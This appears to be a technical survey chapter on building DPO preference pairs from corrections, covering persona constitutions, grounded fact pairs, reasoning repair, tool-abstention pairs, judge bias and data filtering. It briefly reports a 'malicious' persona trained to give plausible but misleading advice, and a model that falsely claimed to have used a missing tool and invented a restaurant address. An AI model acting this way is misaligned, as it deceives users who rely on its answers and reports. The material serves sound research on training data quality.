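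When beta is 1, the terms without help cancel, and the trained model answers exactly as the reference model did with help. A smaller beta exaggerates the effect of the help. This is useful if the help supplies the right date, but it could turn a personality trait into a caricature.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used this approach, with a constitution as the help, to give assistants a persona. They wrote constitutions for eleven personas, including humorous, loving and malicious ones. Each has about ten first-person statements, such as the humorous assistant's statement that it is not afraid to tease gently.

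A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen responses in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The students (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) wrote the rejected responses to the same prompts without the constitution. A rejected response need not contain a mistake; it is worse only because it lacks the persona. Because a different model writes the chosen responses, DPO also amplifies any other differences between GLM's writing and the student's.

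After DPO, Maiya and colleagues had each model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained it on these texts with SFT. To test how robust the persona was, they had the untrained model answer a question in its usual style, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". A classifier predicted the persona from the second answer. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was as follows:

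| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The preference pairs alone therefore produced a persona that was usually recognisable but often lapsed when the conversation had started without it. A judge model also found the fully trained models more coherent than the DPO-only ones in 75% to 88% of comparisons. This may be partly because the DPO-only models exaggerated, since Maiya and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, but they did not compare different values.

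Maiya and colleagues report that the personas had little effect on general ability, except for the malicious one. This is roughly right for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Llama's score fell from 67.4 to 65.3 with the loving persona. But with the same persona, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The malicious constitution prescribes plausible but misleading advice. Many of its chosen responses were subtly wrong answers to ordinary questions, and Llama's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 59.2 to 41.9. DPO trains a model toward the chosen response whether or not it is better than the original.

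**A document as the help.** Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, gave the model the facts it lacked. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions about passages from Wikipedia. The model being trained, which had already been through a round of SFT, answered each question in three ways:

1. With the passage in the prompt, it gave one answer by always taking the most probable next token. This answer, $y^*$, is the candidate for the chosen response.
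2. With the passage, it gave ten more answers by random sampling, $y_c^1$ to $y_c^{10}$.
3. Without the passage, it gave ten answers by random sampling, $y_r^1$ to $y_r^{10}$.

A small separate classifier then estimated $C(a, b)$, the probability that two answers contradict each other, and Yeo and colleagues averaged these estimates into two scores:

$$S_L = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} C(y^*, y_c^k), \qquad S_K = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} C(y^*, y_r^k)$$

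A high $S_L$ means the model's answers contradict each other even when it is given the passage, so the candidate is unreliable. A low $S_K$ means the model gives much the same answer without the passage, so it has little to learn. Yeo and colleagues kept a question only if $S_L$ was below 0.5 and $S_K$ was above 0.5. They used the answer from the third group that most contradicted $y^*$ as the rejected response.

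Suppose the passage gives 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, and every answer written with the passage gives that year too. If seven of the ten answers written without it give 1859, $S_K$ is about 0.7, and one of the seven becomes the rejected response. If only three give 1859, $S_K$ is about 0.3, and the method treats the date as already learned and drops the question.

Yeo and colleagues tested models with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 200 new questions. GPT-4 used the source passage to compare each model's answers before and after DPO, and training improved truthfulness at all three sizes. Filtering the pairs helped the two smaller models but not the largest. Yeo and colleagues also trained the models on chosen responses that GPT-3.5 wrote without the passage. The smallest model did worse with these than with its own answers written with the passage. The two larger models won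 more comparisons when trained on GPT-3.5's answers but also lost more, which Yeo and colleagues attribute partly to errors in GPT-3.5's knowledge.

A stronger model was still involved, since GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and a third of the answers for the SFT round. The test questions came from articles outside the training set, so the trained model is very unlikely to have learned the tested facts from the training passages. DPO must have changed something more general, perhaps how readily the model invents details, but we can't tell what from the win rates.

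### Repairing failed reasoning

A long mathematics solution can go wrong at a single step, which the model may be able to fix without outside facts. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) generated 3,600 solutions by having a model attempt 450 problems with eight prompts, each calling for a different strategy, such as working backwards from the goal. Qwen 2.5 7B, acting as judge, scored each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence, with the most weight on correctness.

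Any solution that scored below 0.4 went back to the same model, with instructions to repair local mistakes and keep the strategy. The judge then scored the new version. The cycle stopped when the score reached 0.6 or after five rounds. A repaired solution entered the data only if it scored higher than the original. Mohsin and colleagues report that 87.8% of attempts succeeded within three rounds.

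This process adds little knowledge. The model is told that its solution contains a mistake and tries again, and the judge selects the attempts that look better. Selection over several rounds also favours solutions that the judge overrates. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, so some of the repairs counted as successful are probably still wrong.

The threshold is also an odd choice. Mohsin and colleagues say that a solution with sound reasoning and a minor arithmetic error scores about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. The arithmetic error should be the easiest to repair, yet a solution that scores 0.5 is never sent back for correction.

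Mohsin and colleagues trained in two phases. The first used pairs that contrast the best strategy for a problem with the others. The second used 2,680 pairs within a single strategy, most of which contrast a repaired solution with the original. On DeepMath, a set of hard problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model improved from 64.2% to 66.1% in the first phase, and the second phase added 3.7 points to reach 69.8%. On U-MATH, the hardest of the test sets, several weaker models got slightly worse. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that local repairs don't help with problems that need a new idea.

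### Admitting that a tool is missing

Sometimes the model cannot produce a right answer, and the best response is to admit it. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Reasoning Trap*, using models that call external tools such as a search engine or a booking system. They wrote requests that required a particular tool, then withheld it. In one case, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to look up the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool that did not exist in the conversation. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

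Reinforcement learning on tool use made the problem much worse. Yin and colleagues then tried to fix the model with two kinds of preference pair. When the needed tool is missing, the chosen response says the model cannot call it, and the rejected response invents the tool and its output. When the tool is available, the chosen response calls it, and the rejected response needlessly refuses. Without this second kind of pair, every chosen response would be a refusal, and the model could learn to refuse everything.

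To label the pairs, a developer only has to know which tools the prompt provides. Nobody needs the restaurant's address.

The table shows how often each model hallucinated when it had no tool and when it had only an irrelevant one. The last column shows each model's reward on SynTool, a separate set of tasks where the right tools are present.

| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Tool-use reward |
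|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with an instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After reinforcement learning and DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reduced hallucination far more than the instruction did, reversing a little over 60% of the increase in both settings, but it also removed almost half of the improvement in tool use. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the model less useful, but one DPO run is weak evidence that the loss is unavoidable. The pairs meant to prevent needless refusal may have been ineffective. A model that hallucinates in 90% to 100% of cases where it should decline probably seldom refuses when it has the right tool, so those pairs would mostly have taught it to avoid a mistake it rarely made.

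### Damaging a good answer to make the rejected one

When good answers already exist, a developer can create the mistakes instead. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to compare two accounts of the same event and list the passages that agree, conflict or appear in only one account. The chosen response was the reference list. The rejected response was either a flawed list from a much weaker model, Llama 3.2 1B, or a copy of the reference list that they had damaged by removing items, adding wrong ones or replacing right ones with wrong ones. The wrong items came from the same two accounts, so they looked plausible.

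They also kept the two lists close in length, so that DPO could not learn to prefer longer or shorter answers. The number of items in a flawed list from the weaker model could differ from the reference's by at most a quarter, or by one item in short lists.

The results for Qwen3-8B are F1 scores, which here penalise both missing and wrong items.

| Training | Agreeing passages | Conflicting passages |
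|---|---|---|
| None, plain prompt | 40.7 | 18.5 |
| None, best prompt | 40.7 | 22.7 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 |
| SFT on the reference lists | 60.0 | 50.8 |

DPO helped somewhat with agreement but made almost no difference to conflict. After training, three of the four models scored lower on conflict than their best prompted score. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that the signal was weak because the two lists in a pair often differed in only a few items.

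Another possible reason is that the training data largely lacked the untrained model's main mistake, which was listing too many conflicts. About 13% of the conflicts that Qwen3-8B listed were right, and it found about 40% of the true ones, so it listed roughly three times as many as there were. The reference lists contain about two conflicts on average, so Qwen3-8B would have listed about six, while a typical rejected list had between one and three. On agreement, where DPO did help, Qwen3-8B listed only about 1.3 times as many items as there were, so its mistakes were much closer to the constructed ones. These are rough calculations from averages, and Hossain and Karmaker did not test rejected responses from the models they were training.

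The DPO loss does not reveal such a mismatch, because it starts at the same value for every pair. If the model would never give the rejected response, training can widen the margin by making that response even less probable. The loss then falls while the model's own mistake remains as likely as before. For example, if a model always gives 1859 as the date for the Suez Canal, a pair that rejects a randomly chosen false date, such as 1912, would have this effect.

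### The methods compared

| Method | Reviser | Source of added knowledge | Cost | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Stronger model | What the stronger model knows | One call to the stronger model per pair | Changes of style along with the correction |
| Critique and revision | The model itself | Written principles | Several generations per prompt | Cannot correct a belief the model holds |
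| Constitution in the system prompt | Separate teacher model | The constitution and the teacher's abilities | A written constitution and one teacher response per prompt | Teacher's style mixed with the intended traits |
| Source document | The model itself | The document | 21 generations per question, plus contradiction checks | Needs a reliable document for every question |
| Repair of reasoning | The model itself | The judge's scores | Up to five rounds of repair and scoring | Repairs that satisfy the judge but are wrong |
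| Abstention | Any writer who can see the tool list | Which tools are available | Low, since nobody has to find the answer | Less effective use of tools that are available |
| Damaged good answer | None; a weaker model or a program supplies the mistake | The existing good answer | A good answer for every prompt | Mistakes that the model does not make |

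## Deciding that the correction is better, and removing bad pairs

In most correction pairs, the correction is labeled as chosen because it was written later, on the assumption that the revision improved the response. That assumption can fail in several ways. Suppose a user asks about the moons of Mars and the model answers, "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. William Herschel discovered them in 1877." The date is right, but the discoverer was Asaph Hall. The table shows four bad corrections of this answer.

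| Failure | Correction | What DPO reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| New error added | "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. Asaph Hall discovered them in 1787." | The right name together with a wrong date |
| Correct content deleted | "Mars has two moons." | Saying less |
| Nothing changed | "Mars has two moons, named Phobos and Deimos. William Herschel discovered them in 1877." | A turn of phrase |
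| Both still wrong | "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. Percival Lowell discovered them in 1877." | One wrong name over another |

*Label noise* refers to pairs in which the response marked better is not better. In the last two rows neither response is better, so swapping the labels would not help. The first two rows are harder to classify, because a reader who wanted the discoverer's name might still prefer the version with the wrong date.

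### Exact answers and tests

When a question has one right answer, a program can check the original and corrected responses against it. For code, a developer can run the same tests on both and keep the pair only if the original fails and the correction passes. This is the most reliable check where it applies, but a corrected function may pass every test and still crash on an empty list if no test covers that case.

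Even a weak version of this check can remove a lot of data. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with the 3,000 preference pairs released with Light-R1, an open recipe for training reasoning models on mathematics. They removed repeated problems and pairs whose two solutions had the same final answer, which left only 1,659 pairs. In some of the discarded pairs, the chosen and rejected solutions were identical. To rebuild the dataset, they had a small reasoning model attempt 5,000 other problems and used its solutions as rejected responses only when the final answer was wrong, which added 2,475 pairs.

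Comparing the two answers with each other is a weaker check than comparing each with a known solution. If they differ, at most one is right, and both may be wrong. A program that compares the answers as text may also count 1/2 and 0.5 as different.

A response can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether an automated action on a phone had worked by comparing the screen before and after it. For each action, they sampled five responses, each containing an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict. The chosen responses were those whose verdict matched a human-checked label, and the rejected ones gave the opposite verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a response can easily be right for the wrong reason, and DPO then makes the faulty explanation more likely too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a correct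 verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

### Human reviewers and judge models

When no program can check which response is better, people or a judge model must decide, and how reliable they are depends on the question. The scholars who compared answers on Islamic ethics for Sencar and colleagues agreed with one another barely more often than chance. When Wu and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3 rate how obvious the flaw in each rejected solution was, human checkers agreed with 96% of the ratings they reviewed. But DeepSeek-V3 had been told which solution was correct, so this agreement doesn't show that it could have identified the correct one itself.

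This suggests asking reviewers narrow questions about each correction. "Does the new version fix the fault, and has it added or lost any facts?" is easier to answer consistently than "Which version is better?", and it covers all four failures in the table.

Judges can also match human ratings closely on less clear-cut tasks. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied rewrites of people's explanations for bad events, such as changing "I have no talent" to "the company had no money for raises". Llama 3.3 70B scored the rewrites from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.946 with the mean of three human raters, where 1 would be an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.901 and Qwen 3.5 9B 0.834. However, the sample deliberately covered a wide range of quality, and ranking a terrible rewrite below an excellent one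 is easier than choosing between an original and a light edit of it.

A judge's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. Guo and colleagues tested several models on 1,082 phone actions that people had checked:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Valid actions accepted | Invalid actions rejected | Share of accepted actions that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 51% | 95% | 93% |
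| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 77% | 92% | 58% | 74% |

The last column is calculated from the other columns and the makeup of the test set. GUI-Owl is more accurate overall, but filtering with GPT-5.2 would produce a much cleaner dataset, because a filter keeps only the examples the judge accepts. GPT-5.2 also discards about half of the good examples. That may be acceptable when corrections are easy to produce, unless the discarded half contains most of the examples of some particular kind.

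Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. If the correction always comes second, a judge that leans towards the second response will tend to confirm that the correction is better even when it isn't. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes feedback on an answer, revises the answer and then compares the two versions. The system alternates their positions to avoid this problem.

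Suppose a judge cannot tell the two versions apart and picks the second one 70% of the time. If the correction is always shown second, 70% of worthless revisions pass. Randomizing the order reduces this to 50%. If the judge sees the pair in both orders and must prefer the correction each time, only 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, pass, assuming the two verdicts are independent. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark for judge models, uses consistency checks that can turn a verdict into a tie, which is a good reason to drop a correction pair.

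### Scores with a minimum difference

When a reward model or a judge gives scores, a stricter rule is to keep a pair only if the correction scores higher by some minimum amount. If a reward model's scores fit the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance that a rater would prefer the correction, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Points on a judge's ten-point scale don't convert to probabilities this way, so the minimum has to be set by trial or convention.

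Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used such a threshold for a family of Japanese models. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the model they were training, and the judge gpt-oss-120b scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided that the top score was at least 7 and exceeded the lowest by at least 2.

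The minimum top score guards against pairs in which both responses are bad. Requiring a gap would not exclude these, since scores of 4 and 2 are also two points apart. The gap is meant to guard against scoring errors, but it offers less protection than it seems to when the pair consists of the best and worst of several samples. If all four responses are equally good and the judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest scores will differ by two points or more about half of the time.

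If one original and one correction were equally good, the correction would score two points higher only about 8% of the time. The same threshold is therefore much stricter for correction pairs. It also removes more good pairs, because a judge may well give 7 to an answer with a wrong date and 8 to the same answer with the right date.

### The author's size or reputation

The easiest way to label a pair is by which model wrote each response. If a large model wrote one and a small model wrote the other, the large model's response is labeled "chosen" without anyone reading either. Trusting a correction because GPT-4-turbo wrote it relies on similar reasoning.

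Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked how often such labels are right. They built pairs from larger and smaller versions of the same models and compared both responses with the known answers. They could check a pair's label only when exactly one response was correct.

| Larger and smaller model | Task | Decidable pairs | Label right in decidable pairs |
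|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B and 3B | Search | 21.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 4B and 1.7B | Search | 19.2% | 89.0% |
| AceSearcher 7B and 3B | Search | 20.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Search | 17.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B and 1.5B | Reasoning | 23.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 4B and 1.7B | Reasoning | 20.3% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Reasoning | 18.8% | 66.7% |

In the search tasks, the models worked as agents that looked up information over several steps. Part of the advantage there may come from a filter that removed badly formatted responses only from the chosen side. In reasoning, a third of the decidable labels were wrong. Out of every 100 DeepSeek-R1 pairs, about 16 had a right label, 8 had a wrong one, and 76 could not be decided.

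Sun and colleagues say that both responses were usually wrong in the undecided pairs. That is surprising for the reasoning pairs, which use grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. The six models used for these pairs score between 62% and 84% on GSM8K's test problems, so one would expect many pairs with two right answers. Perhaps the exact-match comparison missed correct answers in an unexpected format. Whether the answers were right matters because a pair of right answers may still teach the model something useful about how to explain a solution, whereas a pair of wrong ones makes it more likely to give a wrong answer.

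DPO on these labels still improved Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than any that wrote the pairs. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 77.2 with the DeepSeek-R1 pairs, to 74.7 with the Qwen3 pairs and to 73.3 with the Llama pairs. DPO can therefore learn from labels with many errors if they are right more often than wrong, and some training losses explicitly allow for such errors. But these labels came from models of clearly different ability, and a model that revises its own answer is no stronger than the one that wrote the original.

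### A judge related to the reviser

If GPT-4o both writes and judges the corrections, its approval is weak evidence that they are better, because models tend to favour their own text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a judge also favours the output of other models trained on text the judge wrote.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then used SFT to train separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the students, on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the students against one another. To measure how much judges favour their own students, they compared two judges at a time. They took the win rate that a judge gave its own student and calculated the percentage by which it exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate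 of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's score is then 20%, because 60 is 20% higher than 50. The final score is the mean of the two judges' scores.

The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, so each student won roughly 1.6 times as often when its own teacher was the judge as when the other teacher was. The bias was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, and every large score involved Gemini. The next table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini changed with the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

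| Relation of data writer to judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When the large models only labelled pairs for DPO instead of writing answers for SFT, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This result is reassuring if a judge only compares samples, but less so for corrections, because the reviser writes the chosen response itself, as in the SFT experiment. Li and colleagues did not test correction pairs. The bias could well be larger for them, because the judge would be reading the reviser's own words rather than a student's imitation of them.

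The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they probably did not favour them deliberately. Style and formatting appear to contribute to the bias, since the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove traces of style. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

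Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's bias towards its students on human-labelled comparisons. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student than wrongly preferred the other model. Changing the prompt left this gap about the same, moving it from 17.8 to 18.3, while adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

A simpler precaution is to use a judge from another developer, but licences can make this difficult. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues allowed only models with open licences to produce training data. As a result, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of their SFT answers, filtered them, and later labelled the DPO pairs. Both responses in each pair came from the model in training, so any bias would favour whichever sounded more like gpt-oss-120b.

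Independent judges can at least show, after training, whether a model has only learned to produce what the labelling model prefers. Zhou and colleagues labelled their pairs with Llama 3.3 70B. After DPO, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash and a human expert 100 pairs of rewrites, each with one from before training and one from after. Neither judge was given the scoring criteria or told which rewrite was which. Gemini preferred the rewrite from after training in 79 pairs and the expert in 84, so the model had learned more than Llama's preferences.

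### Remove the pair or flip the label?

When a judge prefers the original to the correction, a developer can drop the pair or flip its label, making the original the chosen response. Flipping saves data, but it amounts to replacing every label with the judge's verdict. Suppose 85% of the corrections are real improvements and a judge is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the reviser's. After flipping, 80% of the labels are right, which is fewer than before. If the developer instead keeps only the pairs on which the judge agrees with the label, the share of right labels is

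$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.80}{0.85 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.20} \approx 0.96$$

Filtering removes 29% of the pairs. Mistakenly flipping a correction pair is particularly harmful because it trains the model to repeat its own error.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared these options in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets. The datasets contain comparisons between responses rather than corrections. For each combination of method and dataset, they trained Llama 3 8B with SFT and then DPO, and scored the trained model's responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. Four of the methods use a committee of six public reward models. The "majority" rule applies when at least four of them prefer the rejected response, and the "unanimous" rule when all six do. The table shows average scores; higher is better.

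| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest reward gaps: flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
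| Unanimous committee: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority of committee: remove | **7.29** | **4.25** | **8.48** | **6.83** |
| Majority of committee: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs that a majority disputed gave the highest score on every dataset. Flipping labels gave a lower score than no cleaning in 17 of 20 cases, counting a fifth flipping method that the table omits.

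To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority disputed and 50 that it did not. Many of the disputed pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Both responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so flipping the label could not fix the pair. Some of the disputed labels were also correct.

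A little arithmetic shows why a majority might do better than one judge or a unanimous committee. Suppose each reward model is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The three rules would then remove the following shares of pairs:

| Rule | Correctly labelled pairs removed | Wrongly labelled pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge disagrees | 30% | 70% |
| At least four of six disagree | 7% | 74% |
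| All six disagree | 0.1% | 12% |

Real reward models share training data and make some of the same mistakes, so the actual advantage is smaller. Yeh and Li explain the advantage differently. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge must pick one and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee splits and tends to remove them. But their rule removes a pair only when at least four of the six votes go against the label, so an even split keeps it. If the votes were coin tosses, the committee would remove only 34% of these pairs and so keep more of them than the single judge.

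The majority rule's lead is also less clear than it looks in the table. The scores came from a reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models on the committee. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each trained model with the one trained on uncleaned data, on 200 prompts. Removal by majority had the highest share of wins and ties only on HelpSteer2, at 75%. Counting ties as successes makes this measure generous. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored above 50%, although only three raised the average reward.

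Some of the differences are hard to attribute to label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the unanimously disputed pairs nearly halved the score, but the majority rule, which removes all of those pairs and more, produced the best score in the table. Each figure is a single score with no error range, so small differences mean little.

Yeh and Li repeated the test of the majority rule with four other models. The rule raised the average reward in all eight cases on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Since none of the four datasets has verified labels, the benchmark cannot be used to tell how many of the removed pairs were wrong.

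### Filters in recent recipes

Recipes from 2026 combine a source of labels with a few mechanical rules.

| Recipe | How it labels pairs | What it requires of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, helpfulness | Best and worst of four samples by judge score | Top score of at least 7 out of 10; gap of at least 2; longer answer at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter |
| LLM-jp-4, safety | The same, with a safety score | Top score of at least 4 out of 5; gap of at least 1; same length limit |
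| Q-Reflector | Verdict compared with a human-checked label | Complete, correctly formatted responses; no duplicates; no unresolved dispute over the label |
| Light-R1 audit | Existing labels, plus new rejected solutions with wrong answers | No repeated problems; different final answers |
| Rewrites of explanations | Best and worst sample by average judge score | Gap of at least 0.5 on a five-point scale; no near-duplicates |

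The LLM-jp-4 rules left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Q-Reflector's 880 phone actions yielded 559 pairs, with up to two pairs per action. An action yielded no pairs if its five sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong, even though a correction would be most useful when all five were wrong.

The mechanical rules catch some failed corrections without any knowledge of the subject. In the Mars example, the correction that deletes almost everything has 4 words against the original's 13, far outside the allowed length ratio of 1.5. Zhou and colleagues also discard near-duplicates, pairs that score above 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The correction that only adds "named" scores 0.96, so this rule removes it. The corrections that introduce a wrong date or a wrong discoverer pass both rules, and only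 a fact check would catch them.

The near-duplicate rule is also risky for correction pairs. It was designed for independent samples, where high overlap means the two responses barely differ. Replacing one wrong word in a response longer than 20 words gives a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, so the rule would discard a correction that only changes 1859 to 1869. For corrections, it is safer to remove only identical pairs and have a judge or a person decide whether a small change matters.

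## How the correction should differ from the original

A correction can differ from the original in how much of the text changes and in how much better the answer becomes, and a bigger change to the text does not always mean a bigger improvement. For example, if an answer dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859, a reviser can fix the mistake by changing one digit. The reviser can also fix it by rewriting the whole answer, adding the exact day (17 November 1869) and a sentence about who built the canal. But a complete rewrite may also keep the wrong date.

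Designing the correction raises two questions. The first is whether it should be a small edit or a fresh answer. The second is whether DPO needs a chosen response that is good in itself, or only one that is better than the rejected response by a large enough margin. Only the first question has direct evidence from corrections. Experiments on the second use pairs whose responses come from separate attempts at the prompt, usually by different models, so applying their results to corrections requires some justification.

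### A small edit or a fresh answer

The evidence on the first question comes from a training experiment with CLAIR, the method in which GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on the CLAIR pairs and on each of the three other sets of pairs they had made from the same prompts.

They trained on each set with each of five losses: DPO, SFT on the chosen responses, a paired version of a loss called KTO, and two losses of their own, APO-zero and APO-down. APO-zero explicitly pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, whereas DPO only widens the difference between them. Each of the 20 runs made 18 passes through its data with beta at 0.1, saving a checkpoint after each pass.

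The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. GPT-3.5-turbo decides whether a response matches the known answer. The June 2024 and August 2024 versions have different questions. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the change in percentage points, first for the best of the 18 checkpoints and then for their mean.

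| Pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 0.55 / −1.68 | 5.05 / 2.77 | 7.65 / 2.93 | 5.95 / 4.39 |
| Two answers from Llama, judged | 4.00 / 0.56 | 5.20 / 2.71 | 4.65 / 0.02 | 5.35 / 2.19 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | 1.10 / −0.74 | 4.30 / 2.85 | 0.80 / −1.99 | 4.65 / 1.26 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh one | −5.00 / −6.94 | −3.10 / −4.40 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −4.85 / −12.02 |

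The last cell may be a misprint, because the fresh-answer figures for APO-zero and APO-down on the August questions look swapped. The other pair of numbers is 1.65 and 0.16. Either way, the fresh answers did far worse than the revisions.

The main result is the gain of 7.65 points from revisions with APO-zero, which closes 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. But the best-checkpoint figures overstate every run's gain, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same questions they report results on. The highest of 18 random draws from a normal distribution is about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, on average. For DPO on Llama's judged answers, the June scores had a standard deviation of 1.61 points across checkpoints, so a run that fluctuated randomly around its mean gain of 0.56 points would have a best checkpoint of about 3.5, compared with the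 reported 4.00. The mean gains avoid this problem, but they give the eighteenth pass as much weight as the first, and few developers train for that long. *Olmo 3*, for example, used a single pass.

With plain DPO, training on revisions worked no better than training on judged samples. It did worse on the June questions and about equally well on the August ones, and its length-adjusted gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.65 points, against 4.98 for judged samples. The case for revisions over judged samples therefore depends on APO-zero, where revisions produced a higher mean gain on both sets of questions. DPO on revisions gave a mean loss of 1.68 points on one set and a mean gain of 2.77 on the other, so neither figure alone is a safe summary.

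The evidence for revisions over fresh answers is much clearer. After DPO on fresh answers, even the best of the 18 checkpoints scored lower than the model had before it. The DRIFT experiments showed similar damage when ChatGPT's replies were the chosen responses and Qwen's own were the rejected ones.

With SFT, however, GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers worked better than the revisions. Imitating them gained up to 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August, compared with 0.95 and 2.70 for the revisions. The fresh answers did harm in DPO because they were contrasted with Llama's own answers, not because they were bad. A fresh answer differs from Llama's in outline, tone and formatting as well as in accuracy, and DPO amplifies all of these differences. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that more of the differences in a revision are improvements.

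A developer could not have spotted the problem from the training curves. On 100 held-out pairs from each set, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and so the margins between them, changed in much the same way for revisions as for fresh answers.

Revisions keep their advantage without training on pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split up the pairs and used the original KTO loss, which needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Models trained on the revisions still gained up to 3.75 points in June and 5.80 in August, while those trained on fresh answers lost at least 3.25 points in June and gained at most 0.30 in August.

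It is less certain what the model learned from the revisions. More than half of the 7.65 points came from TriviaQA, which makes up 267 of the 988 June questions. Accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2% on TriviaQA but fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on the 231 MMLU questions. The best models from the other three sets also gained on TriviaQA and lost on MMLU. Llama probably didn't learn so many trivia answers from about 29,000 revisions on mixed subjects, so training may mainly have changed how it responds to short factual questions.

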